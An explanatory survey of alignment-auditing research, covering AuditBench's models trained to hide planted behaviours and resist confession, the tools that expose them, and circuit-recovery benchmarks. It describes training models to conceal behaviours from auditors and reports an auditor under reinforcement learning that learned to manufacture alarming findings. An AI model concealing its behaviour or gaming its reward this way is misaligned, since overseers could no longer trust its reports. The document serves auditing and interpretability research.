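The 2026 comparison between the NLA and the SAE is fair in practice for the tests without training data. Both tools were trained on the same general text, and an auditor with access to the target's weights can always start an NLA from them. The comparison is less fair for the tests with all the training data, because an auditor who has that data could also train an SAE on it. The 2025 results suggest that such an SAE would have worked better than the one used in the comparison.

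### Putting the scores side by side

| Study | Auditor | Tools | Training data | Grader | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, March 2025 | Three human teams | Chat, SAEs, data search | Representative sample | Researchers who trained the target | 3 of 3 |
| Marks and colleagues, March 2025 | One human team | Chat | None | Researchers who trained the target | 0 of 1 |
| Bricken and colleagues, July 2025 | AI agent | Chat, data search, interpretability tools | Searchable | Original grader for AI agents | 13% |
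| Bricken and colleagues, July 2025 | AI agent pooling many runs | The same, plus earlier findings | Searchable | Original grader for AI agents | 42% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chat, with or without an SAE | None | Claude Opus 4.6 with a revised rubric | Under 3% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chat and an NLA | None | Claude Opus 4.6 with a revised rubric | 12–15% |

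The scores in the last column don't show how much auditing improved between 2025 (13%) and 2026 (12–15%), or whether it got much worse after the human teams. The 2025 agents could search the training data, which held the answer, while the 2026 agents in the last two rows could not. The similar scores also don't show that an NLA now helps an auditor as much as the training data did in 2025. The auditor, its software and the grader also changed, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned against a direct comparison. Bricken and colleagues had also used the game to develop their agents, which may have raised the 13%.

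Comparisons within each study are much safer. The best is between the last two rows of the table, because both used the same target, auditor, software and grader, and neither gave the auditor training data. It shows that an NLA can help an AI agent find this model's secret when nothing else the researchers tried did so reliably. The two SAEs in the 2025 study also make a good comparison, because the important difference between them was whether their training text included the invented documents. The comparison between human teams is the weakest, because it relies on a single team that lost without the training data and might have lost with it too.

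All of this evidence comes from one target with one secret. The original target is private, so outsiders can't test their own tools on it, although Anthropic has released an open copy built on Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic's researchers could still make the most obvious missing comparison by giving the 2026 auditor the 2025 SAE, which was trained on the invented documents, and marking the auditor's reports with the 2026 grader. That would show how the NLA compares with the older tool at its best, and how much of the difference between the two years' results came from the auditor and the grader.

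## Newer tools on a fixed set of models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench has 56 public models and is a broader test than Anthropic's auditing game. Since its release in February 2026, several groups have tried newer methods on it and reported higher scores. Most of them also changed the auditor, needed extra access or used an earlier version of the models, so the higher scores alone don't show how much better the tools are.

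### Two ways to plant a behaviour and two ways to hide it

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each time with one hidden behaviour. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a particular context. For example, one model praises everything that Anthropic employees show it but treats everyone else normally.

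The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. This second group learned from descriptions rather than examples, much like the target in Anthropic's game.

Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They collected confessions and had a language model rewrite them to remove anything revealing. They trained half of the models only to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also makes the original confessions less likely. Each of the 14 behaviours therefore appears in four models, one for each combination of planting and hiding methods.

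According to the March 2026 post by Sheshadri and colleagues, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the secrecy training, and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The first KTO models sometimes continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. The researchers traced this fault to the training data, in which an average of 11% of the KTO examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The fourth and latest version of the AuditBench paper reports the new results, and the AuditBench scores below come from it unless stated otherwise. Anyone comparing a new tool with the published scores needs to check that both used the corrected models.

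### The scores that later tools have to beat

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It works in 13 settings, one with chat alone and 12 with chat plus one tool. In each setting it does 16 runs per target, with ten guesses per run.

The black-box tools include prefilling (writing the start of the target's reply), text completion, and user persona sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Each of the three also has an automated version in which a second language model writes the prompts.

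| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, the automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

A later tool has to beat 35.5% to be worth adding to a chat and 58.0% to be the best choice. The 58.0% is the average for automated text completion across four groups of equal size, and its results varied widely between them. This tool asks a model to continue raw text, and it worked well on document-trained models, which learned their behaviour from raw text. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those that had learned secrecy by imitation and in 82.6% on those trained with KTO. It must therefore have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained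 models.

Automated user persona sampling was particularly good at exposing the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. Among models that had learned secrecy by imitation, it led the auditor to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained model. When the target had to invent a user, it often wrote one who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then tried users from different AI companies and noticed the difference in how the target responded. The auditor rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped.

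The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. One kind of steering pushed the model towards honesty, and the other pushed it towards the state a model is in when someone has written the start of a confession for it. The logit lens turns an activation from partway through the network into the words the network would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

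| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned secrecy | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

These effects almost cancel out, so the white-box tools did about as well on average as no tool. Honesty steering accounts for part of this poor result, since the other four tools average roughly 39%, a few points above chat alone. Activation oracles and confession steering were the best of the four, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group.

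The auditor did worst on the transcript-trained models with KTO, averaging 22.2% across all settings. On these models, nine of the original study's 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

### The tool-to-agent gap

A full set of runs is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an auditor. In one test, they collected a tool's output on a fixed set of prompts and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from it. In another, a stronger model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each piece of output was good evidence for it. A tool passed for a target if at least 10% of its output was good evidence.

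Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the auditor much, and the researchers give three reasons for this tool-to-agent gap.

One problem is that the auditor uses its tools too little or uses them badly. For example, it ignored text completion in most runs. When it had prefilling, it often started the target's reply with words the target would probably have written anyway. The automated tools partly solve this problem by writing the prompts themselves.

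A tool can also distract the auditor. Petri's reports helped the auditor find the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Auditors that read the reports questioned the target about a third as often as those that didn't. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which auditors without the reports almost never raised.

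The auditor can also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For example, one model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy. Evidence for a behaviour is much easier to recognise when you already know what the behaviour is.

A good score without an auditor therefore doesn't establish uplift. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* uses the two auditor-free tests to evaluate NLAs on these models, after NLAs helped in Anthropic's game. It found that the most useful descriptions were the ones from which the NLA rebuilt the activation least accurately. This suggests which descriptions to show an auditor, but measuring uplift still requires giving them to an auditor and counting the wins.

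### Comparing the target with another model

Several newer methods use model diffing, which compares a model with a reference, usually the same model before its latest training. This suits AuditBench because anyone can download the original Llama. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces two such methods.

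The white-box one is called SVD rank truncation. AuditBench's makers left Llama's own weights alone and trained adapters, which are small sets of numbers added to them. If W is one of the original tables of weights, the target uses W + ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change into separate pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activation, v, and writes to one direction in the output, u. The number σ sets its strength, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The auditor adds only the strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, to the original weights and asks the resulting model about itself.

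This might work because the first piece does so much of the work. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* measures this with the stable rank, which is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) ÷ σ₁²

A stable rank of 1 means there is only one piece. If the strengths are 4, 2 and 1, the stable rank is 21 ÷ 16, or about 1.3, and the first piece accounts for 76% of the total squared strength. In an example from AuditBench, most of the tables had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The post suggests that the strongest piece holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession, so removing the weaker ones makes the model honest again. It describes this as speculative, with no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly.

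To test the technique, the post's researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions designed to get a confession. They gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses. It succeeded on 85–98% of document-trained models but only 18–38% of transcript-trained ones. If the ends of each range are the scores for the two kinds of secrecy training, the four scores average about 60%.

The contrast supports the idea that truncation undoes the secrecy training. Document-trained models confessed far more readily before that training, so truncation had more to recover. Transcript-trained models may confess less because they have too little information about their own behaviour to describe it, or because their changes are spread over more pieces.

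It is less clear how much truncation improves on automated text completion, which already averages about 85% on document-trained models. The post used GPT-5 in a single pass instead of Haiku in a long investigation. Its example of stable ranks comes from a smaller version of the benchmark built on Qwen 3 14B, and if the scores do too, they aren't directly comparable with the Llama ones. A simple control would be to give GPT-5 the same 15 answers from the untruncated models, so that any difference in score would be due to truncation.

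Truncation also did worse on an open copy of the reward-model sycophant from Anthropic's game. With one piece, GPT-5 identified none of the sycophant's 52 quirks. It identified three quirks with either two or three pieces, and with three pieces it also began to suspect reward models. AuditBench is a favourable test because each of its models has only one behaviour to isolate.

Adversarial decoding, the workshop paper's black-box technique, compares the probabilities that the target and the reference give each possible next token, and exaggerates the difference when choosing one. Suppose the target gives a revealing word a probability of 0.1% and the reference gives it 0.001%. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce the word, but adversarial decoding can, because the word is 100 times more likely in the target. The paper reports that the technique performs as well as SVD rank truncation.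 It can also work without the original model, by using a reference prompted to behave safely.

Researchers can also compare the two models' probabilities for whole passages. A method published in May 2026 gives the target about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary text and lets it continue them. It then calculates the perplexity of each continuation under both models. For a continuation of n tokens, this is

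exp(−(1/n) Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁))

and a high value means that the model considers the text unlikely. The auditor reads the continuations that are likely for the target but unlikely for the reference. With this tool, the AuditBench auditor's average success rate was 73%, the highest of any method described here, and an unrelated model worked nearly as well as the original Llama as the reference.

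This is probably also progress on the transcript-trained models, the harder half of the benchmark. Even if the tool had succeeded every time on the document-trained models, it would have needed 46% on the transcript-trained ones to average 73%, compared with about 31% for automated text completion. But the result may come from the faulty KTO models, which tended to invent user messages that could have leaked information. The result also means that many of these models reveal their behaviour when continuing unrelated text, which a model that was really hiding something might not do.

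Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved a method that uses a language model to find differences between two models without examining their internals. The improved method performed about as well as a more complicated one based on SAEs and usually described the differences more abstractly.

### Training a model to describe itself

Researchers can train a model to explain its own behaviour instead of interpreting it from outside. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one adapter that could be added to any of these copies to make it describe its behaviour correctly. None of the training copies came from AuditBench.

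With the adapter added, 50 of AuditBench's 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time. An auditor with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But these figures are from before the KTO models were corrected. In the latest AuditBench paper, automated text completion scores 58.0%, so it isn't clear that the adapter is still ahead. Someone would need to test both on the corrected models to find out.

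The adapter also tends to report behaviours that the target doesn't have, especially ones from its training data. AuditBench hardly penalises this, because every target has a hidden behaviour and the auditor gets ten guesses. False alarms would matter much more to a developer checking a model that might be normal.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the open copy of the reward-model sycophant. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 quirks, compared with two without it, but never mentioned trying to please reward models. In Anthropic's game, by contrast, the NLA helped auditors find this common cause of the quirks but not many more of the quirks themselves.

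Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter on copies of a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour. With this adapter, 8–10% of answers reported the behaviour, compared with 22–26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained. So the method is better at finding what recent training changed than what was already there. Model diffing has a similar weakness, since a behaviour shared by the target and reference models produces no difference.

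Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, guessed at a behaviour, trained the target model on 200 examples of something similar, and measured how quickly it picked the behaviour up. A model that already has the tendency should need less training than one that doesn't. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the examples were answers that dismissed safety checks and called for AI to be released quickly.

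The researchers trained only a random fraction of the adapter's weights, because ordinary training teaches the behaviour to any model and hides whether a model already had it. When they trained 10–20% of the weights, the method clearly separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B they were built on. The researchers had selected these seven because the models showed their behaviours clearly.

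This is useful for checking a suspicion, but the auditor needs to have one first, and coming up with one is the main task in AuditBench. Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit, so it has no score to set beside the 58.0%.

### Training a better auditor

The tool-to-agent gap suggests that researchers could also improve results by improving the auditor. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, the model AuditBench uses, to investigate models that were given a hidden behaviour in their instructions. Writing a behaviour into the instructions takes much less compute than training it into the weights, so the auditor could practise on many cases.

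Their first two attempts failed. One rewarded the auditor for findings that looked concerning, and the other for identifying the planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. The second reward is quite close to AuditBench's own measure of success, so training an auditor directly on the benchmark's score could cause similar problems.

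They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. Half of the training cases had no planted behaviour, which kept false alarms rare. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality on new cases, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0. Training also changed its typical approach from pressing for a confession to running controlled experiments, in which it varied one situation after another to see how the target's answers changed.

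Rosu and Wang report that this skill transferred to AuditBench's models, although their summary gives no success rate on those models. The transfer is encouraging because the auditor had trained only on behaviours written into instructions, while AuditBench's are in the weights. To measure the gain, researchers could run the trained and untrained Haiku on the same targets with the same tools. They could then give both an SAE and see whether it helps the better auditor more.

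### Which gains come from interpretability

| Method | What improved | Result on AuditBench | Main problem in comparing it with 58.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD rank truncation | Use of internals | 85–98% on document-trained models, 18–38% on transcript-trained | Different auditor, and needs the original model |
| Adversarial decoding | Prompting and sampling | About the same as SVD rank truncation | Needs a reference model |
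| Ranking continuations by perplexity | Prompting and sampling | 73% | May have used the faulty KTO models |
| Introspection adapter | Use of internals | 59% | Older scores, and many copies needed for training |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Use of internals | Separated seven models from the original | Checks a guess instead of finding the behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning | Auditor | Transfers, no success rate given | Not a new tool |

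"Use of internals" covers a wide range of methods. SVD rank truncation and introspection adapters both change a model's weights to make it talk more openly, and the auditor then reads its ordinary answers. Neither method explains how the model produces its behaviour. If interpretability means explaining a network's computation, the AuditBench scores are much weaker evidence of progress than they appear to be.

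Readers raised a similar criticism in a forum discussion of Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement. One pointed out that the researchers had trained the targets to resist black-box attacks, which ought to have given white-box tools an advantage. Instead, the training seemed to hurt black-box and white-box tools about equally, and the white-box tools mostly failed to outperform the black-box ones. This reader had considered such a bad result unlikely and called it "a meaningful negative update" on using interpretability for auditing. Another largely agreed, but thought the result counted mainly against current tools, since many possible white-box methods remain untried.

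A participant who had spoken to the AuditBench researchers passed on their explanation of why chat alone did so well. The researchers said that the secrecy training worked for many behaviours but not at all for others, that ten guesses made success fairly easy, and that it is hard to train a model to hide something from every new kind of prompt. This explains the high baseline but doesn't answer the criticism of white-box tools.

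The criticism seems right about SAEs and the logit lens on these models. The case for activation oracles is stronger, since they found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, almost as often as the best black-box tools did. A weak auditor might partly explain these results, although stronger auditors made no difference in the test by Karvonen and colleagues. They also note that it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

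*Pando* (2026) argues that AuditBench is a poor way to isolate what interpretability adds, because an auditor can often get the hidden information by asking enough questions. One remedy is to report results separately for behaviours that auditors rarely find by chatting. A white-box tool can't add much on a behaviour such as flattery, which chatting reliably reveals, but it could add a lot on the favouritism towards Anthropic staff, where every white-box tool in the original study failed.

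## Rerunning circuit recovery

Circuit-recovery methods are meant to explain how a network does something, which most of the tools with the highest AuditBench scores don't attempt. Researchers still often test circuit-recovery methods on the name task that Wang and colleagues studied in 2022, in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

Gupta and colleagues describe a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. One attention head detects that a name occurs twice. A second head passes that name on as one to avoid. A third, called a name mover, raises the scores of all the other names, which leaves "Mary" as the best answer.

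### From patching one head to scoring every connection

The basic technique for finding such parts is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a second prompt with one important change, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", and save its activations. This prompt doesn't repeat a name, so the model has no reason to prefer Mary to John. They then run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. If Y is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", the component's effect is

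Y(original prompt) − Y(original prompt with the component patched)

If patching a head lowers Y from 4.0 to 2.5, its effect is 1.5.

Patching can badly underrate a component that has a backup. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026). Ordinary patching gave the name movers an effect of only 0.14 and their backups 0.74, because the backups took over when the researchers patched the name movers. When they also held other later components at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

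ACDC, the 2023 program that removes unimportant connections one by one, tests each connection by patching, which takes a separate run of the model each time.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of those runs by estimating every effect from gradients. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes it as a first-order approximation to patching, which means that it treats the network's response as a straight line:

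effect ≈ (h − h′) · g

Here h is the signal on the original prompt, h′ is the signal on the second prompt, and g is the gradient of Y, or how fast Y changes with the signal. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the connections.

EAP's straight-line estimate can be inaccurate. Suppose a signal is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the second, and Y rises by one for each unit of the signal until the signal reaches 1, then levels off. Patching the signal from 3 to 0 would lower Y by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero.

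EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) takes the gradient at m points on the way from the second prompt to the original and averages them:

effect ≈ (h − h′) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) ÷ m

With ten evenly spaced points in the example, the gradient is 1 at three of them (0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) and 0 at the rest. The average gradient is 0.3, which gives an estimated effect of 0.9, close to the true value of 1. This method requires m backward passes instead of one.

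Mask optimisation gives each connection a value between 0, which replaces its signal, and 1, which keeps it. Training adjusts all the values together so that the network does the task with as few connections as possible. The method can therefore account for components that work together. However, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) warns that the training is often unstable and needs a lot of tuning.

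In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran all four methods on the name task, 30 times each. They gave every circuit 963 connections, the same number as the 2022 circuit. They then replaced all the signals outside each circuit and counted how often it gave the same answer as the whole network.

| Circuit | How the method chooses connections | Same answer as the whole network |
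|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | By hand | 99.0% |
| ACDC | Removes connections one at a time | 94.7% |
| EAP | Gradient at one point | 90.5% |
| EAP-IG | Average gradient over several points | 98.1% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | Learned mask | 85.6% |

For comparison, the 2022 circuit agreed with the network 48% of the time when the researchers replaced three quarters of its connections with random ones.

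On this task, EAP gained speed but lost accuracy, and EAP-IG more than recovered that accuracy. The mask method may have needed more training, since the researchers limited it to 300 updates. Of the four methods, the mask method had the highest average on two of the three other tasks they tried in ordinary language models, and by far the lowest on the third. None of the methods beat the circuit that people found by hand in 2022. An AI agent might recall that circuit, but these methods use only the network's signals.

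### Faithfulness at many sizes

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is the average Y for the whole network, m(C) is the average when only the circuit C works normally, and m(∅) is the average when every signal comes from the second prompt. If these are 4, 3 and −1, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8.

A larger circuit usually scores higher, so a comparison at a single size can mislead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore have each method produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and summarise the results in two ways. If k is the share of the network in the circuit, the circuit performance ratio is

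CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

and the circuit-model distance is

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A high CPR is good, and the best possible CMD is 0.

Suppose two methods produce circuits with these levels of faithfulness:

| Share of the network | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If straight lines join the points, method A has a CPR of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. Method B has a CPR of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.7 and a CMD of 0.9. Method B scores much better on CPR but much worse on CMD, although the two methods are identical up to 20%.

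Method B's medium-sized circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole network does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. CPR is useful for finding the parts that help a network do a task well, while CMD is better for explaining what the network does, including its mistakes.

### Networks with a known circuit

InterpBench makes it possible to compare a circuit with a correct answer, which neither score does. Of its 86 networks, 85 implement short computer programs and one implements the simplified name circuit.

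During training, Gupta and colleagues took the network's activations on one input and inserted them while it processed another. They made the same swap in the program and trained the network to respond as the program did. They also added a penalty for effects from components outside the circuit, because without it a network could behave perfectly while doing part of the computation outside the circuit.

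In the 16-network test where ACDC beat subnetwork probing, Gupta and colleagues also scored EAP and EAP-IG on how well they ranked the true connections. Plain EAP did badly, but EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC. They take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The researchers also argue that InterpBench is a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit in such a small network won't be reliable on a large one. That is mostly reasonable, although the networks' unusually small gradients may have hurt plain EAP's results. The answer key may also be imperfect, because when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the intended circuits affected the output too.

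### Old and new methods on MIB

MIB covers larger networks. It has four tasks: the name task, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Its five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and a small InterpBench network with a known circuit. Researchers can develop a method on public examples, but the official scores come from a private test set. For the name task, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public examples.

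Mueller and colleagues found that mask optimisation and attribution methods such as EAP-IG did best. EAP-IG generally beat EAP, and choosing individual connections worked better than choosing whole components. Taking the replacement signals from a second prompt instead of using averages also helped.

A separate part of MIB tests methods for locating variables inside a network. When a network adds 27 and 64, for example, one variable is whether to carry a 1. A method has to identify which part of an activation stores that variable. MIB then copies that part from the network's run on one sum into its run on another, and checks whether the answer changes as it should if only the carry had changed.

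The best of the original methods was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses examples of the variable to learn where it is. SAE features did no better than raw neurons (the individual numbers in an activation), with one exception. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores. For the carry in Llama, averaged over layers, DAS succeeded 54% of the time, neurons 47% and SAE features 38%. In Gemma, all three scored between 31% and 33%. The exception was the variable for a city's continent in Gemma, where the best layer scored 72% for SAE features and 71% for neurons.

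Mueller and colleagues say their results make them more confident that "there has been real progress in the field". The comparison of EAP with EAP-IG supports this, since EAP-IG corrects a known fault in EAP and scores better. But SAEs, a popular new tool, did not improve on a very simple one.

### The shared task and the leaderboard

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP with those from a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another recalculated EAP-IG's scores on random samples of the training data and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. It also controlled how many of the chosen connections had to help the right answer. The third team scored whole paths from the input to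 the output.

These are the results on the name task, from Arad and colleagues:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Patching each connection separately | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| More careful choice of connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
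| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, so the GPT-2 small column has almost no room for improvement. A different model would be better for rerunning this task on CMD.

A CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 must come from different sets of circuits built from the same method's output, because CMD is never smaller than the difference between CPR and 1. One set presumably contains the connections that help most, and the other contains those with the largest effect, whether helpful or harmful.

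Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable but find no clear winner. The team that chose connections more carefully entered nine of the eleven reported combinations of model and task, and beat EAP-IG on CPR in seven of them. On CMD it won three, tied three and lost three, including a large loss on multiple-choice questions with Llama (0.45 against 0.14). The other two teams covered only three combinations each.

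The entries for locating variables had larger gains. One team added a non-linear step to DAS and raised the success rate for locating a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. But a flexible enough tool can compute a variable that the network doesn't use, so Arad and colleagues want more checks before accepting that such a tool has found something in the network. A simpler version of the team's method did about as well, which is mildly reassuring.

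The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop, and in September 2026 Arora and colleagues reported a large improvement. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, is a form of mask optimisation. At each training step, it picks at random how many components to keep, so it learns a single ranking that has to work at every size. It had an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

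On average across sizes, circuits with a CPR of 5.6 favour the right answer several times as strongly as the whole network does. This is expected, because Arora and colleagues trained the method to make this preference as strong as possible. They note that faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide low ones at others. They also note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, and that even a random ranking scores about 0.25 because the circuit eventually includes everything. They added a compactness score, which measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits, and their method did well on that too.

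Vaidyanathan and colleagues retested the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. They summed 1 − CMD over MIB's twelve combinations, counting addition and subtraction separately, and got 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution and 9.1 for their own method, JuntaLearner. Those totals correspond to average CMDs of about 0.92 and 0.24. Random circuits in the shared task had CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75, so Matryoshka Attribution, the leader on CPR, may be worse than random on CMD.

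This comparison disadvantages a method that wasn't trained to minimise CMD. It also used circuits made of whole components, while the 5.6 is for individual connections. However, JuntaLearner's 0.24 isn't impressive compared with the older EAP-IG, which averaged about 0.07 in the shared task when choosing individual connections.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much removing a circuit damages performance on the task, on a scale where 1 equals the damage from patching every attention head. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with its default settings, Matryoshka Attribution scored 0.55, and patching one head at a time scored 0.64. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over patching, a much older technique, is speed on large models. It took about 15 minutes on Llama, while patching took 97.

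The same experiment shows how much an old method's settings can matter. EAP scored 0.39 when the researchers ranked heads by the size of their effect, and 0.56 when they put the most helpful heads first. That change raised the score more than replacing EAP with Matryoshka Attribution would have, which is another reason to tune old and new methods equally.

Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) tested a method on MIB's prompts and scores and found it comparable to EAP and EAP-IG.
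- *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a mask, matched the 2022 name circuit better than ACDC did. It did worse than ACDC on a published circuit for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete an end year that is later than the start year.
- *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradient step in EAP and EAP-IG, and reports CMD on Llama. Its results can't be set beside the 5.6, which is a CPR.
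- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG at the size of ACDC's circuits. In the four larger models it tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy and EAP-IG's only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to be faithful.

EAP-IG may be good at finding fairly large circuits but poor at finding small ones. That would reconcile the last result with the first table in this section, where EAP-IG beat ACDC when both methods' circuits had as many connections as the human circuit.

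### What replaces the missing signals

All these scores depend on whether researchers replace the signals outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that this choice changes how faithful a circuit appears to be.

In MIB, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small's name task when it estimates the effect of swapping in signals from a second prompt, and 0.29 when it estimates the effect of swapping in averages (lower is better). But MIB's test also swaps in signals from a second prompt, which favors the first version. On the network with a known circuit, the version with averages is better at ranking the true connections first, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. This is only one network, so the difference may be chance, but it gives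 no sign that the version with the much better CMD is closer to the true circuit.

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested directly whether faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits of the same size. They began with published circuits for four tasks in ordinary language models and known circuits from ten InterpBench networks. They made alternatives by replacing some of each circuit's components or connections, from a single one up to three quarters of them, with others chosen at random.

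They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its output probabilities with the whole network's. On 100 new prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the network (or, for Greater-Than, a correct answer). They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with better faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

When the replacement signals came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4–8% of the pairs of altered circuits in ordinary language models and 1–16% in InterpBench. Using zeros instead caused many more misrankings. On Greater-Than, it raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was right 26 percentage points less often than the other on average.

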